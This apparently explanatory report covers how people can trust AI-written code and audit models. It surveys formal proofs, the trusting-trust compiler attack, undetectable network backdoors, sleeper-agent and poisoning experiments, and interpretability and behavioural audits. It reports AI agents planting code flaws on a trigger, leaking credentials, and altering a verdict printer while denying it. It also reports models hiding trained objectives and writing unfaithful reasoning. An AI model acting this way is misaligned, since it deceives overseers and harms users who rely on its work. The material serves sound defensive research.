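A guard can enforce rules about amounts, orders and earlier steps because software can read these from records. It can't enforce "refund only items that arrived damaged" if the only evidence is the customer's word, or "explain a refusal honestly", which depends on the meaning of the model's text. For delegated rules like these, people still depend on the model's behaviour or on a reviewer.

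A rule's class also depends on how someone formalises it. If the store's rule about refunds over \$150 only meant blocking them, the guard enforced it, but if it also required a transfer to a person, the rule was delegated.

### Having the model write a program to do the work

The 2023 post *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* takes the idea of a reusable program further. It suggests using an opaque model to write a readable AI system that does the work in its place. The argument can be set out in five steps:

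1. People can rely on an output if they can check it or if they have good reason to trust whatever produced it.
2. They can't check many of the outputs they want most, such as chess moves from a player much stronger than they are.
3. An opaque model can write a program that produces such outputs.
4. The program is readable, so people can work out how it behaves without trusting the model that wrote it.
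5. People can therefore rely on the program's outputs, including the ones nobody checks.

The post applies this to the medical adviser that must never recommend homeopathy. Instead of training and testing a language model, the developers could have a model write an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying explicit rules. If the program can only recommend treatments from a fixed list, they can confirm that it will never recommend homeopathy to any patient by checking that homeopathy isn't on the list.

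This works so well because the property is simple. Checking that the program recommends the best treatment is much harder. Doctors would have to judge the rules, including how they combine for a patient with several illnesses. Patients also describe their symptoms in their own words, and turning those words into something the rules can use would probably take a language model. If the model misinterprets "my chest feels tight", the program still won't recommend homeopathy, but it may recommend a treatment for an illness the patient doesn't have.

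The third step is a claim about what models can do, and some evidence beyond business workflows supports it. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on 62 simple algorithmic tasks and automatically converted what the networks had learned into Python code. The conversion succeeded on 32 tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs directly, solved 30, and the two methods together solved 43. The post doesn't require the program to work as the network does, so either method would be suitable.

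Readable programs are also easier to repair by hand than large networks. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) describes short programs that control a simulated robot on a grid. People raised one program's score from 0.86 to a perfect 1.0 with three edits.

Comments on the post raise two main objections. One is that hard tasks may have no readable program. Every known example of general intelligence, in brains or neural networks, comes from a large, messy optimised system whose workings may be too complicated to write out in a form people can follow.

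The post anticipates this objection, arguing that a complete explanation of how a network does a chief executive's job would be a readable program for that job, so if no such program exists, complete interpretability is impossible too. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers to wait for complete interpretability, but it doesn't show that the programs exist. Interpretability can also be useful when far from complete, for instance if it reveals one dangerous tendency, while a program that does only part of an executive's job leaves the rest to someone else.

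A mixed program may be a reasonable compromise. Strong chess programs combine ordinary, readable code that searches through possible moves with a small network that scores positions. People can't fully explain the scores, but they can see that the network only scores positions and that the program plays only legal moves.

The other objection is that a program made of many ad hoc rules may be brittle. Interesting tasks have many unusual cases, and a commenter expected a model trained from scratch to handle them better than hand-written rules would. The post's author had no example of a hard task where rules do better, but replied that the main problem with such systems has been the labour of building them. IBM's question-answering system Watson took a large team four years to build, whereas many language models working together might put 1,000 years of work into a program over a weekend.

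More labour would let a program cover more unusual cases but would also make it longer. If a programmer writes 5,000 lines a year, 1,000 years of work comes to five million lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person reading full time would need more than 12 years to read them. Even if every line were clear, nobody might understand the whole program. A proof could replace the reading for properties that people can state formally, such as "never recommends anything outside this list". But "gives good advice" has no formal statement, so a very long program may be little easier to trust than the network it replaces.

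Another commenter asked how anyone would know that the model writing the program was safe. The author replied that in theory nobody has to know, if people can verify the program, but conceded that in practice the model must be willing to write the code without hiding flaws that reviewers can't detect. The author expected this to be easier to achieve than making an independent AI agent safe, because writing software is a limited task that doesn't require lasting goals. That description fit a model answering one request in 2023 better than it fits agents that now work on a large program for hours.

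## Generators that may be hiding something

Reviewers can learn where mistakes tend to be, such as in the hard parts of a job or the ambiguous parts of a request, but someone who plants a flaw on purpose can put it where reviewers don't look. This may be a concern even for people who don't believe that models have intentions of their own. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) lists a compromised model provider, poisoned training data and prompt injection as ways for a deliberate flaw to get into generated code. A generator is *hostile* here if its flaws are deliberate, whatever the reason.

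### A flaw at one input in 2^64

Suppose a function should accept one secret access code, a 64-bit number $c$, and refuse all others. The function that the model writes also accepts a second code, $k$. There are $2^{64}\approx1.8\times10^{19}$ possible codes, so the chance that a trillion random tests include $k$ is about

$$\frac{10^{12}}{2^{64}}\approx5.4\times10^{-8},$$

or 5 in 100 million. Running the tests would take more than 11 days at a million a second.

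Random tests estimate how often ordinary use will trigger a flaw, not how easily someone who knows about the flaw can trigger it. When $n$ random tests all pass, the failure rate on inputs of that kind is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so a trillion passes put it below about three in a trillion. That estimate is correct even for this function. If people typed in a billion random codes a day, they would hit $k$ about once in 50 million years. A trillion passes would therefore be very reassuring if the flaw were an accident, but whoever planted the second code knows it and can use it today.

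A proof covers accidental and chosen flaws alike. The specification is

$$\text{for every } x:\quad \mathrm{accept}(x)\iff x=c.$$

A proof of this must cover the case $x=k$. The function accepts $k$, so the proof would have to show that $k=c$, which is false. No valid proof exists, so a sound checker will reject any proof the model submits.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, calls the condition that activates a planted flaw its *trigger* and the code that does the damage its *payload*. In the example, the trigger is the number $k$.

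### What a specification leaves open

A list of plain numbers has only one correct sorted order, so if a model proves its sorting function correct, the function's output is fully determined. Suppose instead that a shop wants its products sorted by price. The specification requires that prices never fall from one product to the next, and that the output contains the same products as the input. If five products cost the same, they can appear in $5!=120$ different orders. A model trained to favour one supplier could write a function that always puts that supplier's product first among them, and its proof would still be valid.

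If every program that satisfies the specification $S$ also has some property $Q$ that people care about, then a pass from a sound checker guarantees $Q$, even if the generator is hostile. Otherwise, at least one program satisfies $S$ but lacks $Q$, and the generator may submit it. An honest generator usually won't, because ordinary programs have most of the properties that people take for granted, such as not sending data to strangers. But people should expect a hostile generator to submit the worst program that $S$ allows.

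The same gap exists in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), a project designed to require as little trust as possible. AI agents wrote and verified checkers for the certificates that solvers produce when they report that a set of logical conditions has no solution. A security analyst might use such a certificate to show that no attack path exists. The agents proved that if a checker accepts a certificate, the conditions have no solution. One checker was tested on five false certificates and rejected them all, including kinds that two unverified checkers accept.

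But the theorem doesn't cover what happens when the checker rejects a certificate. A checker that rejected valid certificates whenever a hidden trigger appeared would satisfy it, and so would one that secretly copied its input somewhere else. Philipp built neither, but argues that every automatic safeguard in the project would let both through. Only people reviewing the specification could prevent this, for instance by also demanding a proof that the checker accepts every valid certificate.

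### Thompson's compiler

Reading the source code would expose a second access code in a short function. Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), describes a case where even a perfect reader of the source would find nothing. It begins with a harmless fact about the C compiler, which is itself written in C. To add a symbol for the vertical tab character, a programmer writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source once and recompiles. The programmer can then change the source to define the symbol in terms of itself, leaving the number 11 only in the compiler's executable file.

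Thompson then used the same effect to hide an attack:

1. Thompson changed the compiler so that it recognised the source of the Unix login program and compiled it into a version that also accepted a password Thompson knew.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this, so Thompson added a second change. The compiler now also recognised its own source, and inserted both changes into any new compiler it produced.
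3. Thompson compiled this source once, installed the resulting executable and deleted both changes from the source.

From then on, the source code of both programs was clean, but every compiler built with the installed one carried the attack. Thompson concluded that checking source code, however thoroughly, cannot protect people from untrusted code, and suggested that trusting the people who wrote it may matter more.

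Wheeler's reply is a way to check, which the programmer Henry Spencer first proposed in 1998. In the simplest case, a suspect compiler $A$ supposedly comes from compiling its own source $s$ with itself. Write $c(s,X)$ for the executable that compiler $X$ produces from $s$. The check needs a second compiler, $T$, from somewhere else:

1. Compile the source with the second compiler to get $X=c(s,T)$. Its machine code will differ from that of $A$, because $T$ has its own way of translating programs, but it should behave as $s$ prescribes.
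2. Compile the source again with the result to get $Y=c(s,X)$.
3. Compare $Y$ with $A$, bit by bit.

If $A$ is a faithful translation of $s$, then $A$ and $X$ are two versions of the same program and produce the same output from the same input, so

$$Y=c(s,X)=c(s,A)=A.$$

If $A$ contains something that isn't in $s$, the files will normally differ, because $T$ would not have added it. This assumes that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, and that $T$ contains nothing that would interfere with this compilation. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted one.

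A match shows only that the source and the executable correspond, so someone still has to read the source. On a web page about the method, Wheeler gives the example of a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that quietly added usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled, which users discovered in 2016. The method typically couldn't detect such additions, but it does reduce the problem to reviewing source code, which people know how to do.

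### When the artifact is a trained network

The closest thing a trained network has to source code is its training data, its training procedure and the random numbers the procedure starts from. A customer could rerun the training from these and compare the result with the network, but a theorem from 2022 implies that the two can match even if there was an attack.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to train a network to approve or refuse loans. The network does well when the bank tests it on a sample of applications. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing the application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount. The company could sell this as a service to applicants.

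Let $h$ be an honestly trained network and $\tilde h$ the company's, each giving $1$ for yes and $-1$ for no. A *backdoor* of this kind has to meet two requirements. With the key, the company can quickly turn any input $x$ into a very similar input $x'$ with

$$\tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x).$$

Without the key, for every efficient test $D$, the difference

$$\bigl|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\bigr|$$

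is negligible, so the test does essentially no better than guessing which network it has. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. What they prove depends on how much the bank can see:

| | The bank can only run the network | The bank has all the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Which networks | Any classifier | Two kinds with a single hidden layer |
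| Assumption | Nobody can forge digital signatures | Certain problems about lattices or networks of points are hard |
| What the bank can't do | Find even one input on which the network differs from the original | Tell the network from an honest one, even with the training data and random numbers |

When the bank has all the weights, the company trains on the agreed data with the agreed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers, which still look random to any efficient test. If the bank reruns the training with those numbers, it gets the same network with the same backdoor.

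The theorem also limits what certificates can do for networks. Suppose a training method normally produces networks whose answers never flip after a tiny change to the input, and an efficient program can certify this for honest networks. If the program is sound, it must reject a network with a backdoor, since tiny changes do flip that network's answers. It would then distinguish the two networks, which is impossible if the method allows an undetectable backdoor. A readable program with a proof avoids this difficulty because its writers can design it to be provable.

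The 2022 result for a bank that holds all the weights covers only networks with a single hidden layer, and its backdoors may be weaker than they sound. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that in one of the constructions, people without the key can efficiently find tiny changes that work better than the company's. They describe later work that extends such backdoors to a class of language models, using cryptographic tools that are still far from practical. Their own result covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and whose later layers meet certain conditions. With the key, the trainer can find pairs of different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical, and this advantage over everyone else grows exponentially with the amount of compression. When the compression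 is strong, no test can reliably detect the backdoor, however much computing power the tester has.

An attacker who only supplies training examples has less power. Kaneko (2026) observes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if training on labelled examples teaches a network to recognise a trigger, then the training procedure is itself a method for learning the trigger. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure. However, the defender first needs inputs that set off the backdoor, and may not have any until after an attack.

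Some defences don't require finding the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers itself, or add random noise to each application before the network processes it. The noise works reliably only if the bank knows how large the company's changes are. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that people can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it, depending on the properties of the task's true answers.

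### Models that researchers compromised on purpose

Experiments with deliberately compromised language models show what training can produce, but not how often it happens in the models companies release. The best-known early example is the "sleeper agents" work that Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) reports that these models misbehaved in response to cues such as a date, and that later safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. It also cites a 2025 study by Jan Betley and colleagues, which found that training a model narrowly on insecure code can make it misaligned much more broadly.

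In their own experiment, they trained a small open model to write secure code for a single user, but to add one security flaw to otherwise working code when the prompt suggested that other AI agents were involved. On 18 new tasks, with six attempts each, the model added no flaws in 108 single-user attempts. When the prompt described several agents, it added a flaw nearly every time, including in 105 of 108 attempts where the prompt also said there would be human review.

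A standard security scanner flagged about 67% of the programs written for the multi-agent setting. Since nearly all of these programs had a flaw, most of the ones it passed were flawed too. Anyone who had tested the model only as a single assistant would have judged its code to be always secure. But an AI auditor that saw outputs from both settings named the trigger in nine of ten runs.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied attackers who can only add documents to a model's initial training text. They trained models of three sizes on text that included 0.1% planted documents, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. Given 32 tries at each request containing the trigger, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest.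 Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced it. The largest compromised models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, against 58.3% for a clean model, so those tests did not reveal the problem.

The reply may also show no sign of the damage. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an experiment in which a compromised agent gives the user the same answer with or without the trigger, but also sends login credentials to an attacker when the trigger is present. Someone could catch this by checking a log of the agent's actions, but not from the answer alone.

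These results weaken the advice to estimate a generator's reliability from its record on similar tasks. That record is useful only if the generator behaves in use as it did in the tests, and a compromised model may not. A sound checker's guarantee doesn't depend on the record, so formal checks become more valuable relative to tests when the generator is hostile.

### Whether a better specification makes motive irrelevant

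One reply is that people should write better specifications. If they care about a flaw, they can add a condition that excludes it, and a sound checker will then reject every program that has it, whatever the model's motive. This reply is correct but incomplete. Even Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, who argue against relying on proofs when the generator may be hostile, concede that a system verified all the way down to a trusted model of the machine would be enough.

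They doubt that people can achieve this for software that controls hardware, because the whole trusted base would have to be right, including a complete formal model of the hardware. If any part is wrong, the proof won't reveal the error. Code written in good faith will seldom depend on such a gap, but a hostile generator can write code that exploits it. For example, the Anthropic and Theorem proofs cover only inputs under 64 MB, which is a reasonable limit for ordinary use, but larger inputs are an obvious place to hide a trigger.

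Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler would instead put a guard, like the one for refunds, between the generated code and the hardware. If the operating system asks to write to disk block 100 and the generated code proposes block 200, the guard rejects the write. They have not built this, and they acknowledge that the code could still do nothing, leak information through its timing, or always choose the worst action that the rules permit.

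A hostile generator can also attack the checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and, for high-risk cases, recommends the comparator, which builds the submitted proof in isolation. In Philipp's project, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the ordinary software around them let attacks through in six places until Philipp fixed it. An AI agent instructed to deceive the system changed the unverified code that prints the verdict so that the code could announce success for a rejected proof, and then reported that it had created nothing.

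The reply works best for a program that can affect very little. A function that checks access codes, running in isolation with a fixed time limit, can only answer yes or no. A short specification determines the correct answer for every code, so the model's motive hardly matters. A program that runs a shop makes thousands of choices, and its owners would have to anticipate which ones could hurt them. They could prevent the supplier trick by requiring products with the same price to appear in alphabetical order, but only if someone had thought of the trick.

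## What examining the model itself can show

The shop's owners might try to find out whether the model that wrote the program favours a supplier, instead of trying to rule out every harmful choice in the program. "Understanding the model" can mean four different things.

A small mistake shows how they differ. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe how Google's open model Gemma-3-27B explained a 50-line animation script containing this JavaScript function:

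```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and misstated it in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

- *Predicting outputs.* Anyone who has seen the 30 attempts can predict that the next answer will probably be wrong, without any idea why.
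- *Explaining one output by its causes.* The names `max` and `min` apparently misled Gemma, since changing them nearly removes the error.
- *Knowing the model's general aims*, meaning what it pursues across many tasks. Nothing here suggests that Gemma was trying to mislead anyone, but a model that was could have written the same sentence.
- *Knowing how developers trained it.* Perhaps the training data contained many functions in which `max` really was the upper limit. That would explain where the habit came from, but not whether it was at work in this answer.

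Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A model with good aims can still misread parameter names, and someone who had read all the training data would still have to run the model to see what it does with this script.

### Questions that checking the output leaves open

Running the function is enough to show that Gemma's range is wrong. It leaves several other questions open:

- How will the model behave on outputs nobody will check? This calls for prediction, because a check covers only the artifact in front of it.
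- Why does the same defect keep coming back? A reviewer could correct the range in a hundred scripts without noticing that the parameter names cause the error.
- Was a flaw deliberate? Anthropic raises a version of this about models that go along with harmful requests, which may have failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and carried on. The answer matters because a deliberate flaw is a reason to suspect everything else the model has written.
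- What should people believe where no checker exists? If a model says that it has no hidden goal, nobody can test that sentence the way they would test a sorting function.

Researchers have five main ways to look for answers, and each is suited to a different kind of understanding.

| Method | What people examine | What it mainly helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing computations | Numbers inside the network, for one prompt | Explaining one output |
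| Probes | The same numbers, over many outputs | Detecting one chosen property, such as lying |
| Written reasoning | Text the model writes before answering | Explaining one output, sometimes aims |
| Behavioural tests | Outputs in staged situations | Predicting outputs, sometimes aims |
| Training-data inspection | The text and examples developers used | Explaining where a habit came from |

### Tracing what the network computes

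When a model processes text, each layer turns one long list of numbers, called *activations*, into another. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input. A single activation rarely means anything to a person, so researchers build a *replacement model* that approximates the network using a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Many features match something recognisable, such as numbers that end in 91.

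*Circuit tracing* draws a graph of how the features influence one another on a particular prompt. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the strength of the link from a feature $s$ to a feature or output $t$ as

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s\to t}$ is its influence on $t$ in the replacement model. If one feature has activation 3 and influence 0.5 on an answer, it contributes 1.5. A rival with activation 2 and influence 0.4 contributes 0.8 to a different answer, so the first answer has the advantage.

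In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a graph of this kind to investigate a suspicious answer. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's auditors gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Someone reading only the answer couldn't tell whether Claude was covering something up. The graph showed that Claude had already worked out an answer while reading the question, and that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

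They also used a newer tool, the *natural language autoencoder*, which consists of two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt version is $\hat h$, training reduces the average of

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2.$$

The descriptions captured only 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. For the misreported answer, they mentioned deception only at the point where Claude wrote 491. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that Claude had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. That reading is reasonable, and two methods support it, but it is still an interpretation.

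Circuit tracing used to require people to sort the features in each graph into groups. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model do the sorting. They tested it on questions that need an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, where the model has to identify Texas before it can answer Austin. The sorted graphs contained the intermediate step for 97 of 100 prompts. Patel and colleagues then processed 1,000 graphs automatically and had another model pick out those a person should review.

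The method still covers one prompt at a time, so it is better for investigating a puzzling incident than for reviewing a year's worth of generated code. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gave this kind of analysis medium confidence, higher than its rating for probes, but described the circuits found so far as messy and often not very faithful to what the original model does.

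### Probes for a chosen property

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's activations $h$ and estimates whether some property is present, such as whether the model is lying. The simplest kind multiplies each number in $h$ by a fitted weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights using examples they have already labelled.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built the largest such set for deception, with 163,016 conversations. Exactly half contain a *knowing falsehood*, a statement that the model believes is false. It is hard to establish what a neural network believes, so they mostly used statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation, such as a tool result.

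They tested the probes on AI agents doing ordinary computer tasks. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to carry out a hidden second task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On one set of tasks, a step from the hidden task scored higher than an innocent step 98.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Among language models that read only the agent's actions, the best reached 97.7%. The gap is small, but probes need orders of magnitude less computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) attributes this to reusing numbers the main model has already computed. This makes probes attractive for monitoring outputs that nobody will read.

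In another test, the researchers trained a hidden goal into one of two models. Both models denied having the goal, so only the second was telling the truth. No reader could tell from the text which denials were lies. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

Most of the training conversations were artificial, and the probes are meant to detect only statements the model knows are false, not misleading statements that are true or honest mistakes like Gemma's. Even a perfect lie detector would therefore miss a bug the model didn't know it had written.

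### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called the *chain of thought*. This is the easiest explanation to obtain, but it often omits what led to the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments that put a suggested answer into the prompt. Models usually adopted the suggestion, even when they would have answered differently without it, and then wrote a justification for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one trigonometry problem, the suggested answer was 4. Tracing the model's computation showed that it had worked backwards from the suggestion, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that led to 4.

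How often a model omits an influence on its answer depends heavily on the set-up. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted a thought into a model's private reasoning, such as that it should avoid mentioning Einstein, and checked whether the model later disclosed it. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the thought in 5.1% of cases when it was blatantly improper and in 35.3% when it was plausible. These models are no longer the best available, and none of these figures is a fixed measure of a model's candour.

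On hard tasks, a model may need its written reasoning to get the answer, yet the text can still leave out a key factor behind that answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning to the difficulty of the task. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures even when the model needs that reasoning. Its standard is fairly lenient, requiring the text to reveal the key factors behind an answer but not every detail of the computation.

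Reading a model's reasoning is still worthwhile. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models that answer clinical questions and had an AI auditor look for them. When the auditor could only prompt the models and read what they wrote, its success correlated at 0.79 with how often their reasoning named the bias. Developers can lose this advantage by training against the reasoning, as in the earlier experiment where models kept cheating and learned to conceal it. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite several incidents in which developers of leading models accidentally put pressure on the reasoning.

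### Behavioural tests

People can also stage situations and watch what the model does, which requires no access to its internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared this with other methods on 56 models they had trained, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model with various tools, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

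The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, which raised the figure to 58.0%. Another tool, which had the target write the *user's* next message, reached 53.2%. With this tool, one target kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator tried claiming to work at different companies and found that the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

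Tools that read activations did worse than these. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but on models trained more strongly not to confess, they were on average slightly worse than conversation alone. Sometimes the tool found evidence that the investigator didn't use. For a model that wrote programs to pass particular tests, one tool found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behavior.

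A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored how well an automated auditor's conversations passed for real use. The auditor won 4.6% of the comparisons, and 32.8% after it received real system prompts, tools and code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it in its output. Their descriptions of its activations suggested this recognition in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the written output never mentioned it. The descriptions also suggested it in 4% of real coding sessions, which they took as the method's error rate.

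Behavioural tests are probably the best general way to predict what a model will do, but only in situations similar to the tests. A good result is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in situations it would recognise as real.

### Inspecting the training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. A reviewer could reject each of these answers, but the model would keep producing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the model's activations in five of these conversations. In each, the target language appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote anything in it, as if the model had inferred from very thin clues that the user was really a speaker of, for example, Russian.

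The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Someone auditing individual answers would have had no reason to look there. Correcting the data could also prevent the defect in answers that nobody would have checked.

Researchers without such a suspicion to guide them can use *training data attribution*, which estimates how an output would have changed if a given example had been missing from training. The Google DeepMind document reports that one such method has handled a collection of 160 billion tokens. The document rates confidence in these methods as low, partly because they don't distinguish examples that taught the model a fact from examples that influenced its style. Outsiders can rarely use these methods, because companies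 seldom publish their training data.

### What different auditors could find

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much access an auditor needs to discover a model's aims. They gave a Claude model a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it.

The objective involved *reward models*, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained Claude on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 answer features that reward models supposedly overrate. These included chocolate in recipes, whether or not it belonged, and not advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

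Checking the outputs one at a time would have been a poor way to find this. Many recipes with chocolate are good, and a reader who noticed the odd ones would learn that the model had a quirk, but not that there was an aim behind it.

According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the model's weights and samples of its training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed despite extensive efforts. Later studies gave AI agents the same task.

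| Auditor | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One human team | Conversation only | Failed |
| Three human teams | Weights and samples of training data | All succeeded |
| AI agents, 2025 | Conversation, interpretability tools and a search of the training data | 13% of runs succeeded, or 42% when a further agent pooled many runs |
| AI agents, 2026 | Conversation and natural language autoencoders, without training data | Some runs succeeded |

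The 2025 experiment doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, since the successful teams had both. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the source of the 13% and 42% figures, describes interpretability tools and the data search as key to success. But one of those interpretability tools worked only if researchers had built it using the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest it may have been a complicated way of searching the training data.

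Their own tool did not need the documents. An agent would ask the model for a recipe, get one with chocolate, and then find that the tool's description of the model's activations mentioned known reward-model biases. An outside auditor with the weights but no training data could do the same. When they built the tool for a later layer of the network, though, its descriptions mentioned specific biases but not the idea that connects them.

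Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected misbehaviour to originate.

Knowing the aim is more useful than knowing a list of quirks. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained another company's model in a similar way but did not reward it for exploiting five of the biases, and it exploited those five as well. An auditor who had found only the trained quirks would not have predicted this, but one who had found the aim could have. The replication also weakens the case for clever prompting, because two techniques that had revealed the original model's secret in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples almost never worked on the new model.

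Four teams and one model are a small sample, and the researchers planted the aim themselves. Even so, conversation is a weak way to find something a model has been trained to hide.

### An explanation is an artifact too

An explanation of why a model wrote something can be wrong or incomplete, just as a program can. If people have to check a program because they can't trust the model that wrote it, they also have to check the explanation, and it's less clear how to do that.

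Some explanations of a network's answers barely depend on the network. The Google DeepMind document describes a 2018 test of *saliency maps*, pictures that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's answer. When researchers replaced the weights of some layers with random numbers, some methods produced much the same pictures. The mathematicians who used a related technique to study knots didn't have to worry about this, because they went on to prove their theorem.

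Natural language autoencoders invent details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description might name a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than specific claims, and that claims recurring at several points in the text were right more often than those that didn't recur. They could check the claims against the text. Nobody has a comparable record of a model's aims, so people have to assume that the same patterns hold for claims about those aims.

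A probe can mislead more systematically. If researchers fit a lie detector only on conversations in which the model answers truthfully, the probe may learn to detect what the model is about to say instead of what is true, because the two always match in those conversations. When the model lies, that probe gets nearly everything backwards. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports such a case. Researchers could easily have concluded from the scores that the model no longer represented the truth, but probes fitted on both truthful and deceptive conversations separated true from false perfectly.

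Karvonen and colleagues propose that a good explanation should help someone predict how the model's behaviour changes when the prompt changes. For example, the explanation "the parameter names mislead Gemma" implies that renaming the parameters will help. They used AI agents to find thousands of unexpected behaviours, mostly in responses to real users' prompts, and to test how changing the prompts affected them. They then gave another AI model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it whether the edit would change the behaviour.

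That model did no better with any of three interpretability tools, including the natural language autoencoder, than with the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's description stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

This is the most important evidence against relying on these tools at present, because the same kinds of tool had helped auditors find behaviours that researchers planted. Planting a behaviour through narrow training leaves traces that are fairly easy to read. Ordinary habits may not leave such traces, so results like those of the 2025 experiment may overstate how well the tools work on models that nobody has tampered with. Even planted behaviours can be hard to find. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing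 Games for Sandbagging*, asked a team to say which of five models were hiding their abilities. The team classified only one of the five correctly, and two once it was allowed to train the models.

The edits are a better guide than the tools, and an investigation that uses several of them costs about one or two dollars. But they are more like tests than proofs, because they show only what happened in the cases somebody tried. A proof about a program can be checked by a small kernel that people have read. No comparable check exists for the claim that a model has no hidden goal.

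Even a correct explanation of the model would not guarantee that a particular program it writes works. A model with good goals that gets 99.9% of its sorting functions right can still write one that drops repeated numbers.

### Using partial knowledge to decide what to check

Knowledge of the model can still be useful even if it guarantees nothing. Reviewers can't read everything, and even unreliable evidence can help them decide where to start.

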